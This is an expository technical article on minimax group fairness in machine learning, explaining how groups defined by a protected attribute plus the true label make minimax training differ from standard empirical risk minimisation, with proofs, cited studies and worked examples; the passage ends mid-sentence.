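# Fairness groups that combine a protected attribute with the true label: why minimax training departs from standard training

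## Groups, group risk and the two ways of training

Minimax fairness rates a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, by its performance on the group of people it serves worst. Minimax training minimizes the error of the worst-off group, whereas standard training minimizes the average error over everyone. How much the two methods differ depends a lot on how the groups are defined, and most of all on whether a group's definition includes the outcome the classifier is trained to predict.

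A hospital case shows why someone might define groups by the true label as well as a protected attribute. In *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) trained a neural network to predict which intensive-care patients would die, using clinical notes from the first 48 hours of each stay at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. After standard training, the network was correct for about 89.5% of patients. Predicting survival for every patient would have been correct for about 88.6%, because only 11.4% died. Among the patients who died, the network was correct for only 19% to 35%, depending on their age and ethnicity.

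### Features, labels and losses

The training data for such a model hold one record per person, with the features $x$ (in the hospital case, weighted counts of 10,000 common words in the notes) and the true label $y$ (died or survived). The developers know the true label only for past patients, so the model has to predict it for new ones. To check for unfair treatment, they also need one or more protected attributes $a$, such as sex, ethnicity or age. The protected attribute may or may not be among the features. Martinez and colleagues left it out, and Diana, Gill and colleagues point out in *Minimax Group Fairness* (2021) that the law can forbid its use as an input in fields such as credit and insurance.

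A classifier $h$ turns the features into a probability for each label. A loss function $\ell$ then scores that prediction against what happened, with lower scores being better. Three losses recur in this field. Take a patient who died, and to whom the classifier had given a 20% chance of dying:

- The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Since 20% is below the usual cut-off of 50%, the classifier predicted survival, and the loss is 1.
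- Cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true label: $-\ln 0.2 \approx 1.61$.
- The Brier score is the squared gap between the probabilities and the truth, summed over both labels: $(0.2-1)^2 + (0.8-0)^2 = 1.28$.

In this form the Brier score runs from 0 to 2. Many authors count only one label, which halves every figure. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a confident mistake can produce a very large loss. The average 0-1 loss is one minus the accuracy, and it is usually what people care about, but it is awkward to train on because it stays flat while the probabilities shift and then jumps when one of them crosses the cut-off. Developers therefore usually train on cross-entropy or the Brier score and report accuracy afterwards.

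### Two objectives

The group risk is the classifier's average loss on the members of one group. For a group $g$ with $n_g$ members,

$$r_g(h) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(h(x_i), y_i).$$

Standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the classifier with the smallest average loss over all $n$ training examples. If everyone belongs to exactly one group, that average is also a weighted sum of the group risks:

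$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i) \;=\; \min_h \; \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\, r_g(h).$$

So standard training implicitly weights each group in proportion to its size. In the hospital data, the largest group, white patients aged over 55 who survived, made up 56.7% of the sample, and the smallest, non-white patients under 55 who died, made up 0.4%. A change in the largest group's risk therefore moves the average roughly 140 times as much as an equal change in the smallest group's risk.

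The minimax objective drops the sizes altogether and looks only at the largest group risk:

$$\min_h \; \max_g \; r_g(h).$$

Suppose a developer has three classifiers to choose from and two groups to serve, one with 80% of the people and the other with 20%.

| Classifier | Risk of larger group | Risk of smaller group | Average risk | Largest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
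| B | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Standard training picks A. The minimax objective rules out A but does not distinguish B from C, because both have a worst-group risk of 0.30. B is still the better choice, since moving from B to C raises the larger group's risk and leaves the smaller group's unchanged. A classifier is Pareto optimal when no other classifier lowers one group's risk without raising another's. Of the three, only A and B are Pareto optimal. Martinez and colleagues define the minimax-fair classifier as the Pareto-optimal classifier with the smallest worst-group risk, which here is B.

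### Why the risks need not be equal

Much of the earlier research on fairness tried to equalise some measure of error across groups, and pursuing that aim strictly would mean choosing classifier C. However, every group does at least as well under the minimax classifier as under any equal-risk one. If a classifier has the same risk $c$ in every group, then $c$ cannot be lower than the minimax value, which is the lowest worst-group risk any classifier can achieve. Under the minimax classifier, no group's risk exceeds that value. Where a Pareto-optimal classifier with equal risks exists, it is also minimax-fair, so the minimax criterion gives up equality only where equality would make some group worse off without making any group better off.

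Such cases are common because some groups are harder to predict than others, however good the model. Martinez and colleagues simulate two groups with a single feature. In the noisy group, the label is positive 30% of the time when the feature is low and 70% of the time when it is high. In the other group, the shares are 5% and 95%. Even a forecaster who knows these odds exactly gets an average Brier score of $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ in the noisy group, against $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$ in the other. A single classifier without access to group membership cannot achieve both scores, and the one that reaches 0.42 for the noisy group scores about 0.35 for the other. Because no model can get the noisy group below 0.42, the remaining gap can be closed only by making predictions for the easier group worse.

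Diana and colleagues give this point some moral weight with the example of software that predicts which children are at risk of harm at home. Most of these families are already disadvantaged, so raising the error for some of them takes nothing from the privileged. However, Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), who themselves study accuracy-based fairness, accept in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* that parity can be the better goal in some contexts. Martinez and colleagues leave the choice to policymakers, and note that anyone who needs equal risks can start from the minimax classifier and deliberately worsen its predictions for the groups with lower risk.

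With only two groups, the Pareto-optimal classifier with the smallest gap in risk between them is also the minimax classifier. With three or more, a developer can shrink the gap between the best-off and worst-off groups by raising the risk of both, and the result may still be Pareto optimal if a third group gains. The minimax criterion rules out this trade because it raises the worst-off group's risk.

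### The same people, split two ways

The groups can be defined in more than one way. Attribute-only groups depend only on one or more protected attributes, as with "women" or "non-white women". Attribute-by-label groups combine a protected attribute with the true label, as with "women who repaid the loan". The table below counts one classifier's mistakes on 1,000 invented patients under both schemes.

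| Group | Patients | Mistakes | Group risk (0-1 loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 700 | 82 | 11.7% |
| Non-white | 300 | 45 | 15.0% |
| White, died | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| White, survived | 600 | 12 | 2% |
| Non-white, died | 50 | 40 | 80% |
| Non-white, survived | 250 | 5 | 2% |

The first two rows show a modest gap of about three percentage points between ethnic groups. The last four rows cover the same classifier and the same 127 mistakes, but the worst group has a risk of 80%.

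If death is the positive label, a mistake about a patient who died is a false negative and a mistake about a survivor is a false positive. The risk of "white, died" is thus the false negative rate among white patients, meaning the share of true positives that the classifier labels negative. The risk of "white, survived" is their false positive rate, the share of true negatives that it labels positive. With 0-1 loss this holds for any protected attribute and any two-valued label. The attribute-only risk blends the two rates according to the base rate $\pi_a$, the share of group $a$ with the positive label:

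$$r_a = \pi_a \,\mathrm{FNR}_a + (1-\pi_a)\,\mathrm{FPR}_a.$$

For the white patients this gives $\tfrac{1}{7} \times 0.70 + \tfrac{6}{7} \times 0.02 \approx 0.117$, as in the table. A low base rate can keep the overall error low even when the false negative rate is high, so a model can be right about nearly nine patients in ten and still miss most of the deaths.

It matters that the groups cover both outcomes, because a classifier can reach a false negative rate of zero by predicting death for everyone. Diana and colleagues remark that this makes minimising the worst false negative rate alone trivial. If survivors also form groups, that classifier has a worst-group risk of 100%, because it gets every survivor wrong.

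### Equalised odds and calibration

Two other fairness criteria use the same quantities, and readers often meet them first. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed equalised odds, which requires the prediction $\hat{y}$ to be independent of the protected attribute once the true label is fixed. For a two-valued label this means

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a, y) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid a', y) \quad \text{for all } a, a' \text{ and for } y = 0, 1.$$

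For the groups in the table, the condition requires "white, died" to have the same risk as "non-white, died", and "white, survived" the same risk as "non-white, survived". The invented classifier meets the condition for survivors (2% each) but not for those who died (70% and 80%). A weaker version, equality of opportunity, requires equal risk only among people with the favourable outcome, such as borrowers who repay.

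Equalised odds does not limit how high the error rates can be. A classifier that missed 80% of deaths in both ethnic groups would satisfy it for the dead. Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone also satisfies equalised odds. They look for the most accurate classifier that meets the condition. A minimax-fair classifier for attribute-by-label groups may violate equalised odds, but it keeps the highest of the four error rates as low as possible. Minimax fairness also compares the error rates of the dead with those of the survivors, which equalised odds does not.

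A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 30%, about 30% turn out positive, and likewise for every other probability. It is calibrated within groups if this holds in each group separately: $E[y \mid a, h(x)=t] = t$ for every probability $t$. Calibration is valuable in a forecast, but it does not prevent the failure in the hospital case. Suppose 100 patients each receive a 20% chance of dying, and 20 of them die. The forecast is calibrated, but with a cut-off of 50% it misses all 20 deaths. Calibration within groups is a sensible requirement only when the groups are defined by the attribute alone. Everybody in the group "white, died" died, so the only calibrated forecast for that group is 100%, which would require knowing the outcome in advance. Even with attribute-only groups, a score calibrated within each group does not, in general, satisfy equalised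 odds, a result by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan that Hardt and colleagues cite.

### Two senses of "intersectional"

The word "intersectional" can mislead here, though it is a natural label for groups that combine several characteristics. It comes from *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), in which the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw criticised antidiscrimination law for treating race and gender as mutually exclusive categories. Her best-known evidence was a set of failed employment lawsuits by Black women, whose complaint did not fit a claim about race or sex alone. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, a 2018 catalogue of fairness definitions, draws the lesson for machine learning that people at the intersection of two groups can face discrimination even if neither group does in isolation. It cites an evaluation of commercial gender-classification systems,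 which found that they misclassified darker-skinned women most often.

Most fairness research uses "intersectional" in Crenshaw's sense. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, define intersectional bias as bias that involves several sensitive attributes together, such as race and gender. "Non-white women" is an intersectional group in this sense and also an attribute-only group.

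"Non-white patients who died" differs from an intersectional group in the usual sense because dying in intensive care, like repaying a loan, is an outcome and not a social identity. When the classifier makes its prediction, nobody can tell who belongs to the group. The eight groups in the hospital study combine survival with age and ethnicity, which are themselves an intersectional combination. Martinez and colleagues explain that they added the outcome because standard training had performed poorly on patients who died, and to show that their method works when group membership is unavailable at the time of use. These practical reasons concern rare outcomes and would apply equally to a population with no social divisions.

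### Where the minimax criterion comes from

The criterion is much older than machine learning. The statistician Abraham Wald studied how to choose a procedure without knowing the true state of the world. Each procedure has a risk, its expected loss, in each possible state, and the minimax procedure is the one whose largest risk is smallest. Wald (1945) presented the idea in *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*, and a book on decision functions followed in 1950. According to a biography at the University of St Andrews, the principle already appears in Wald's first paper on the decision problem, and there is some disagreement over how much it owed to John von Neumann's 1928 paper.

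Fairness research keeps the minimax formula but replaces the possible states of the world with groups of people, which changes the argument for using it. Wald's statistician guards against the worst state because it might be the true one. A hospital serves all its groups at once, so the case for attending to the worst-off group rests on what the hospital owes those patients.

Researchers had used minimax solutions as a form of fairness in scheduling, fair division and clustering, as *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) recounts, before Martinez and colleagues proposed them for group errors in classification in 2020. Variants soon followed. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* extends the idea down the ranking, minimising the largest group risk, then the second largest, and so on. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) changes the yardstick. It measures how far each group has moved from a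 reference risk $r_g^0$ towards a target risk $r_g^*$, and maximises the smallest of the ratios

$$\frac{r_g^0 - r_g(h)}{r_g^0 - r_g^*}.$$

That matters when one group is inherently noisier than another, because a group with high risk no longer counts as neglected if its risk is close to its target.

Meanwhile, a question had come up about whether the original criterion changes anything. Singh and colleagues observed that standard training often does as well for the worst-off group as minimax training, and they identified groups based on labels as a case where the two can differ.

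## Why standard training is often already minimax-fair when groups depend on the attribute alone

The most direct way to serve every group as well as possible is to train a separate classifier for each one. As Diana and colleagues point out, this also satisfies the minimax criterion, since each group gets the lowest risk that the model class allows. But it works only if the groups do not overlap and whoever uses the classifiers knows which group each person belongs to. Singh and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, one classifier trained in the standard way on everybody's data does as well on each group as that group's separate classifier. Minimax training then cannot lower the worst-off group's risk further, however small that group is.

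### What the proof requires

The groups have to be recoverable, meaning that some function in the model class can compute each person's group from the features. This is trivially true if the protected attribute is a feature. Otherwise, other features have to determine it, as date of birth determines age group.

The model class also has to be flexible enough to treat the groups differently. Let $A_g(x)$ be 1 for members of group $g$ and 0 for everyone else. If the class contains two classifiers $h_1$ and $h_2$, it must also contain the classifier that uses $h_1$ inside the group and $h_2$ outside it:

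$$A_g(x)\,h_1(x) + (1 - A_g(x))\,h_2(x).$$

A decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, can do this by starting with a question about group membership and then using different questions on each branch. Singh and colleagues also count random forests (averages of many trees) and neural networks as flexible enough, provided nothing limits the depth of the trees. Logistic regression usually isn't flexible enough. Adding sex as a feature lets it raise or lower the predicted odds of death for all women by the same factor, but blood pressure still has the same effect on the predicted odds for women as for men.

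Finally, each person must belong to at most one group, so a developer who cares about both sex and ethnicity has to use combinations of the two, such as "non-white women".

### The proof

If the groups are recoverable and the model class is flexible, the class that contains classifiers A and B from the earlier table also contains one that makes A's predictions for the larger group and B's for the smaller. Its risks on the two groups are 0.10 and 0.30, so its average risk is $0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.30 = 0.14$, compared with 0.16 for A. Standard training would therefore have picked this classifier over A.

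The general argument is a proof by contradiction:

1. Let $h_{\text{ERM}}$ be the classifier with the smallest total loss on the training data. Suppose that some other classifier in the class, $h_g$, has a lower risk for group $g$.
2. Build a new classifier $\tilde h$ that uses $h_g$ for members of $g$ and $h_{\text{ERM}}$ for everyone else. The flexibility condition guarantees that $\tilde h$ is in the class.
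3. Its total loss is
$$\sum_{i \in g} \ell(h_g(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{i \notin g} \ell(h_{\text{ERM}}(x_i), y_i).$$
The second sum is the same as for $h_{\text{ERM}}$, and the first is smaller, so $\tilde h$ has a smaller total loss.
4. But $h_{\text{ERM}}$ already had the smallest total loss, so $h_g$ cannot exist.

The same steps apply to every group, so standard training gives all of them their lowest achievable risk at once. Singh and colleagues call such a classifier group-optimal. Minimax fairness follows immediately. If $g$ is the worst-off group under $h_{\text{ERM}}$, then for any other classifier $h$,

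$$\max_k r_k(h) \;\ge\; r_g(h) \;\ge\; r_g(h_{\text{ERM}}).$$

A group-optimal classifier is also Pareto optimal and satisfies the stricter criterion of *Lexicographically Fair Learning*. Singh and colleagues show that it is also calibrated within each group if the loss is cross-entropy or the Brier score.

The argument doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups. Standard training gives a group with 0.4% of the records very little weight, but that only hurts the group if helping it would make the model worse for the others. Here it wouldn't, so even a tiny weight is enough.

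However, the proof concerns training risk, and a small group can have the lowest possible training risk and still fare badly on new cases. Standard training ties the weight given to a group's errors to the amount of information the sample contains about that group. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) separates the two. Changing the weight does not add information. A shared classifier has an advantage over separate ones here because a small group can benefit from what the model learns from larger, related groups.

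### When the features reveal only some of the group, or nothing relevant is missing

Perfect recovery is a strong requirement when the attribute is not a feature, so Singh and colleagues consider a group that the features reveal only in part. They call a group $k$-recoverable if some function of the features picks out at least a share $k$ of its members and nobody else. Suppose pregnancy records identify 60% of the women in a dataset and no men. A sufficiently flexible model with standard training then does as well on those 60% as the best classifier trained on women alone. The proof is nearly the same, with the identifiable women in place of the whole group. The result guarantees nothing about the other 40%, and a high enough risk among them could still leave women worse off than under minimax training.

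Another version does without recoverability altogether. It assumes that the label is independent of the group once the features are known:

$$P(y \mid x, g) = P(y \mid x).$$

In the hospital case, this would mean that two patients with identical notes had the same chance of dying, whatever their ethnicity. The best prediction for given notes is then the same in every group, and the groups differ only in how often such notes occur. A classifier that makes the best prediction for every set of features is therefore the best one for each group. Singh and colleagues assume that standard training finds this classifier, which again requires a flexible model. Attribute-by-label groups fail both conditions, as explained in the next section.

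### The same result from the trade-off between groups

Martinez and colleagues had reached a matching conclusion in 2020 by asking what groups could gain at each other's expense. They considered classifiers that minimise a weighted average of the group risks, $\sum_a \mu_a r_a(h)$, where the group weights $\mu_a$ are positive and add up to 1. Standard training is the case in which each weight equals the group's share of the population. With unlimited data and no limit on the model class, the best classifier for both cross-entropy and the Brier score is

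$$h^{\mu}(x) = \frac{\sum_a \mu_a\, p(x \mid a)\, p(y \mid x, a)}{\sum_a \mu_a\, p(x \mid a)}.$$

Here $p(y \mid x, a)$ is the true probability of each label for people in group $a$ with features $x$, and $p(x \mid a)$ measures how common those features are in the group. The shared prediction is an average of the groups' own probabilities, in which a group counts for more if it has a high weight or if these features are common among its members.

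Each group's Brier score then splits into two parts:

$$r_a(\mu) = E_{X,Y\mid a}\big[\lVert \delta^Y - p(y \mid X, a)\rVert^2\big] + E_{X \mid a}\big[\lVert p(y \mid X, a) - h^{\mu}(X)\rVert^2\big],$$

where $\delta^Y$ puts a probability of 1 on the true label and 0 on the other. The left-hand part is the error that remains even when the forecaster knows the group's true probabilities. The right-hand part is the mismatch between those probabilities and the shared prediction, and only this part depends on the weights.

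Lemma 4.3 of their paper gives two cases in which the mismatch disappears. If the label is independent of the attribute given the features, all groups have the same label probabilities at each $x$, so the average equals each group's own. If the features determine the group, only one group occurs at each $x$, so the average is that group's own probabilities. If the features nearly determine the group, the mismatch is nearly zero. In the two exact cases, the set of Pareto-optimal risks is a single point, at which every group has its lowest possible risk. Any positive weights lead to that point, including the group shares that standard training uses.

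### Why the risks can still be unequal

The remaining error can differ a lot between groups, as in the earlier simulation of a noisy group and an easier one. Adding group membership as a feature in that simulation would widen the gap in Brier score from about 0.07 to 0.325, although nobody would be worse off.

The same effect appears in hospital data. Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, predicted deaths among 212,140 patients admitted to Stanford's hospitals. About 0.6% of patients aged 30 to 44 died, compared with 4.1% of those aged 75 to 89. Predicting each group's base rate for every patient in it would give an average cross-entropy of about 0.037 for the younger patients and 0.17 for the older ones, because rarer outcomes leave less uncertainty. The trained model's losses also followed the death rates,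 with few exceptions, and their order was essentially unrelated to how well the model ranked patients by risk within each group. The group that counts as worst-off by average loss may therefore just be the one with the highest death rate.

The measure in *Maximin Relative Improvement* allows for such differences. A group-optimal classifier gets the highest possible score on it because every group has reached its target.

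Minimax training minimises the largest group risk, so once the worst-off group's loss is as low as the data permit, better predictions for the other groups do not improve the objective. *M²FGB* (Pereira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2025) addresses this by minimising a mixture of the average loss and the largest group loss. It uses gradient boosting, which adds small trees one at a time to correct the errors of the trees before them.

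### Tests on 36 combinations of data and groups

Singh and colleagues tested how far their result holds in practice, where it is hard to verify that a model class is flexible enough. They used 36 pairings of a tabular dataset with a way of grouping people. Most came from US census surveys of income, employment and health insurance, and the rest covered areas such as credit, criminal justice and intensive care. The datasets ranged from 299 to 378,817 people, and the groups depended on attributes such as sex, race, age or job. They included the group as a feature, so recoverability held by design. They trained five types of model both in the standard way and with Diana and colleagues' minimax algorithm, then compared the results for the worst-off group.

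They ran two kinds of statistical test, both with a margin of 0.01, which for accuracy means one percentage point. A test of equivalence asks whether the data rule out a difference of 0.01 or more in either direction. A test of non-inferiority asks only whether they rule out that standard training is worse by 0.01 or more. In both, a p-value below 0.05 counts as success. The p-values on held-out test data were:

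| Model | Accuracy: equivalence | Accuracy: non-inferiority | Cross-entropy: equivalence | Cross-entropy: non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.37 | <0.001 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Linear support vector classifier | 0.99 | <0.001 | 1.00 | <0.001 |
| Decision tree, depth 8 | 0.47 | <0.001 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| Random forest | 0.20 | <0.001 | 0.22 | 0.0025 |
| Neural network | 0.92 | <0.001 | 1.00 | <0.001 |

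All ten tests of equivalence fail, but eight of the ten tests of non-inferiority succeed. Where non-inferiority succeeds, equivalence can fail only because standard training may be *better* by 0.01 or more. For the linear support vector classifier and the neural network, the equivalence p-values are above 0.5, which means that standard training beat minimax training on worst-group accuracy by more than one percentage point on average.

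That should not happen on training data if the minimax algorithm works as intended, because no classifier in the class has a lower worst-group risk than the true minimax classifier. Yet the training data show a similar pattern, so the algorithm probably stopped short of the best solution. Singh and colleagues note that it isn't guaranteed to converge for this kind of loss, and they ran it for at most 200 rounds on neural networks, compared with 10,000 on the other models. These comparisons show that standard training does as well as current minimax training, which is a weaker result than the theorem.

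The comparison with separate classifiers for each group avoids this problem because training them involves no minimax step. On the test data, standard training was non-inferior to the separate classifiers for all five model types, on both accuracy and cross-entropy. Random forests also passed the equivalence test on the training data by both measures. This is probably the study's best evidence that the theorem describes how flexible models behave.

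Logistic regression is the clearest exception. Its worst-group cross-entropy was on average more than 0.01 higher under standard training than under minimax training, as one might expect of a simple model. Standard training did not reduce its worst-group accuracy by as much as a percentage point, so the difference was more in the predicted probabilities than in the decisions.

To vary flexibility more directly, Singh and colleagues limited the depth of decision trees. They found standard and minimax training equivalent in training accuracy at depth 8 (p = 0.028) and depth 4 (p = 0.0075), but not at depth 2 (p = 0.14). A tree of depth 2 applies at most two tests to each person, so if one concerns the group, only one is left for everything else. The evidence for equivalence does not weaken steadily as depth falls, since it is stronger at depth 4 than at depth 8. The result at depth 2 does not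 rule out that standard training is worse by a percentage point, but it does not show that it is.

The researchers repeated the experiment without including the group as a feature, on 33 of the combinations (23 for neural networks). Standard training was again non-inferior to minimax training on worst-group test accuracy for all four model types. The researchers did not measure how much the remaining features revealed about the groups, so it is unclear which version of the theorem, if any, explains the result.

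### What other researchers found

Three large comparisons from 2022 had already found similar results. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) trained 17 kinds of model on eight tabular datasets, in more than 340,000 configurations. They divided each dataset into four groups using two protected attributes, usually race and sex. On worst-group accuracy, ordinary tree-based models matched or beat methods designed for fairness or robustness, including group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which trains a neural network on the worst group's loss. Another method did better than the tree-based models in only two cases, and neither difference was statistically significant.

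The trees also took much less computing time. On the largest dataset, about 12,000 runs of the boosting program XGBoost took one day on an ordinary processor, while 3,250 runs of a robust neural-network method took 58 days of graphics-processor time. But the robust methods all used neural networks, which often do worse than trees on tabular data. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that their study therefore cannot separate the effect of the training objective from that of the model. Singh and colleagues later addressed this by using the same model type for both training objectives.

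Pfohl and colleagues kept the model type largely fixed and studied five prediction tasks in three hospital databases, with patients grouped by age, by sex or by race and ethnicity. The alternatives to standard training included separate models, balanced training and five versions of Group DRO. With few exceptions, no alternative improved on standard training for any group. In one of these databases, Beth Israel Deaconess, from which Martinez and colleagues took their intensive-care patients, standard training did best for each attribute-only group. Pfohl and colleagues caution that they mostly used flexible models and large datasets, so they could have missed benefits for simple models or small groups of patients.

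*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared 11 algorithms on ten medical imaging datasets, training over 7,000 models. It measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. No algorithm, including Group DRO, had a significantly better worst-group AUC than standard training. This is weaker evidence than a test showing that standard training is non-inferior, since a modest advantage could have gone undetected. The choice among trained models did make a difference. Training many models in the standard way and picking the one with the best worst-group AUC significantly outperformed the usual practice of picking the best model overall, without significantly reducing overall AUC.

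Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, agree that methods for reducing bias often fail to beat standard training, and suggest that developers may be using the wrong groups. They cite a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex than the other, and balancing the training data by sex did not help. Researchers later found that the model was treating chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that these objects appeared at different rates in men's and women's images. When the researchers balanced the test images for these objects, the gap disappeared.

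Alloula and colleagues recreated this situation in four datasets and trained 306 models using various group definitions. Some definitions greatly improved results over standard training, and others worsened them. These results do not contradict the theorem, because the misleading correlation was in the training data but not in the test data. Singh and colleagues assume no such shift and name this assumption as a limitation.

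### When attribute-only groups do make a difference

On training data, minimax and standard training can differ for two reasons. The model may be too simple to treat the groups differently even when it has the attribute, as with logistic regression or very shallow trees. Or the attribute may be hidden from the model and also change how the features relate to the label. If people with the same features have the same label probabilities in every group, a flexible model does not need the attribute.

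Take a set of patients whose recorded features are identical. Of these, 90% belong to a larger group, in which 80% have a certain disease, and 10% belong to a smaller group, in which 40% have it. If the attribute is hidden, every patient has to get the same prediction, and the Brier scores work out as follows:

| Training | Predicted chance of disease | Larger group's score | Smaller group's score |
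|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, attribute hidden | 76% | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Minimax, attribute hidden | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Standard, attribute as a feature | 80% and 40% | 0.32 | 0.48 |

With the attribute hidden, standard training predicts the overall rate, $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.76$, which is close to the larger group's true rate of 0.8 but far from the smaller group's 0.4. Minimax training lowers the worst score from 0.74 to 0.50 but makes the larger group's score worse. Adding the attribute as a feature does better still for both groups, without changing the training objective. Where the law forbids this, a developer may be able to collect other features that carry the same information. Pfohl and colleagues similarly recommend gathering more data or better features for groups that a model serves poorly.

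## What changes when the true label defines the group

When groups combine an attribute with the true label, adding the attribute as a feature no longer removes the difference between standard and minimax training. A patient's record may show that she is a woman, but the model has to predict whether she belongs to "women, positive" or "women, negative."

### Why the proof no longer works

Singh and colleagues' theorem assumes either that the groups are recoverable or that the label is independent of the group given the features. Groups that combine an attribute with the label meet neither condition, except in a trivial case.

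A function that identifies the group "women, positive" from the features also gives the label of every woman. These groups are therefore recoverable only if the features determine the label. In that case, a flexible model makes no mistakes under either standard or minimax training, so there is no error to trade off between groups.

Independence fails for a similar reason. When $g$ is "women, positive", $P(y=1 \mid x, g)$ is 1 by definition, while $P(y=1 \mid x)$ is below 1 wherever people with the same features can have different labels. The two probabilities are equal only if the features determine the label, which is again the trivial case.

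The proof fails at the step that combines one group's best classifier with another classifier for everybody else. The best classifier for "women, positive" always predicts positive, and the best one for "women, negative" always predicts negative, so each has zero risk on its own group. But combining them requires knowing each woman's label in advance, so a single classifier can have zero risk on both groups only if the features separate the two classes perfectly.

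The weaker theorem about partly recoverable groups still holds but adds little. The features can identify someone as a member of "women, positive" with certainty only if they determine her label, and a flexible model with standard training already gets those cases right.

Singh and colleagues point out that minimax and standard training differed only slightly in Martinez and colleagues' experiments, except on the datasets where the groups depended on the label. A very flexible network complicates this, because it can memorise the label of every training example and so recover the groups, but only in the training data. A later section covers that case.

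Since the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, their failure only makes a difference possible. A small example shows how large it can be.

### A clinic with two groups of patients

Suppose a clinic tests two equally large groups of patients, A and B, for a disease. The test gives a single reading $x$, and the clinic knows each patient's group. In both groups, the readings of healthy patients follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$. In A, 30% of patients are sick, and their readings follow $N(2,1)$. In B, 10% are sick, and their readings follow $N(1.5,1)$, so the test separates sick from healthy patients less well in B than in A.

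With unlimited data and a flexible model, standard training predicts disease whenever its probability is above 50%. For a group with base rate $\pi$ and a mean reading of $d$ among the sick, this happens when

$$x > \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

The cut-off is therefore 1.42 in A and 2.21 in B. A cut-off of $t$ misses a share $\Phi(t-d)$ of the sick and raises a false alarm for a share $1-\Phi(t)$ of the healthy, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The errors are:

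| Group | Share of all patients | Error after standard training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 13.9% |
| B | 50% | 8.8% |
| A, sick | 15% | 28.2% |
| A, healthy | 35% | 7.7% |
| B, sick | 5% | 76.3% |
| B, healthy | 45% | 1.3% |

When the groups are defined by attribute alone, A is worse off. Minimax training on A and B cannot change that, because no classifier that uses this test can get A's error below 13.9%. When the groups also include the label, the worst-off group is instead the sick patients in B, and the classifier misses about three-quarters of them. The low base rate in B causes both results, because it keeps B's total error small and pushes the cut-off to 2.21, well above the average reading of a sick patient in B.

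### The optimal classifier for any set of weights

The previous section gave Martinez and colleagues' formula for the classifier that minimises a weighted average of group risks. The formula, from their Theorem 4.2, holds for any division into groups, so it also covers groups defined by an attribute $a$ and a label $y$. Everyone in group $(a,1)$ is positive, so the probability of a positive label in that group is 1 whatever the features. In group $(a,0)$ it is 0. With these values, the general formula becomes

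$$h^{\mu}(x) = \frac{\sum_a \mu_{a,1}\, p(x \mid a,1)}{\sum_a \mu_{a,1}\, p(x \mid a,1) + \sum_a \mu_{a,0}\, p(x \mid a,0)},$$

where $h^\mu(x)$ is the predicted probability of a positive label.

A direct derivation shows why. Write $S_1(x)$ for the sum in the numerator, which is the total weight of positive cases with features $x$, and $S_0(x)$ for the matching sum over negative cases. A prediction of $q$ at $x$ adds

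$$2\,S_1(x)\,(1-q)^2 + 2\,S_0(x)\,q^2$$

to the weighted Brier score. Setting the derivative with respect to $q$ to zero gives $q = S_1/(S_1+S_0)$, which is the formula above. Cross-entropy has its minimum at the same point. For 0-1 loss, the best choice is simply the label with the greater weight, so the classifier should predict positive when $h^\mu(x)$ is above one half.

In standard training the weights are the group shares, $\mu_{a,y} = p(a,y)$. Each product $\mu_{a,y}\,p(x \mid a,y)$ is then the joint probability $p(x,a,y)$, and the formula reduces to

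$$h(x) = \frac{p(x,\,y=1)}{p(x)} = P(y=1 \mid x),$$

the ordinary probability of a positive label.

The earlier split of the Brier score into remaining error and mismatch also looks different now. Because each group's true probabilities are 0 or 1, the remaining error is zero and the whole risk is mismatch. For the sick in B it is

$$r_{B,1}(\mu) = E_{x \mid B,1}\big[\,2\,(1-h^{\mu}(x))^2\,\big].$$

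The "utopia point", Martinez and colleagues' term for the point where every group has its lowest possible risk, is now zero risk for every group. If the features don't determine the label, no model can reach that point, and the weights determine how the error is divided among the groups.

### If the attribute is visible, the weights only move the cut-offs

In the clinic, each patient's group is among the features. For a patient in A, the terms for B drop out of the formula, and likewise for a patient in B. In terms of odds, what remains is

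$$\frac{h^{\mu}}{1-h^{\mu}} = \frac{\mu_{a,1}}{\mu_{a,0}} \cdot \frac{p(x \mid a,1)}{p(x \mid a,0)}.$$

Within an attribute group, the ratio of the two weights is a constant. Changing it multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor and leaves the patients in the same order of risk. The only thing that changes is which of them end up above 50%. The developer could get the same decisions by keeping the standard model and predicting positive whenever its probability exceeds

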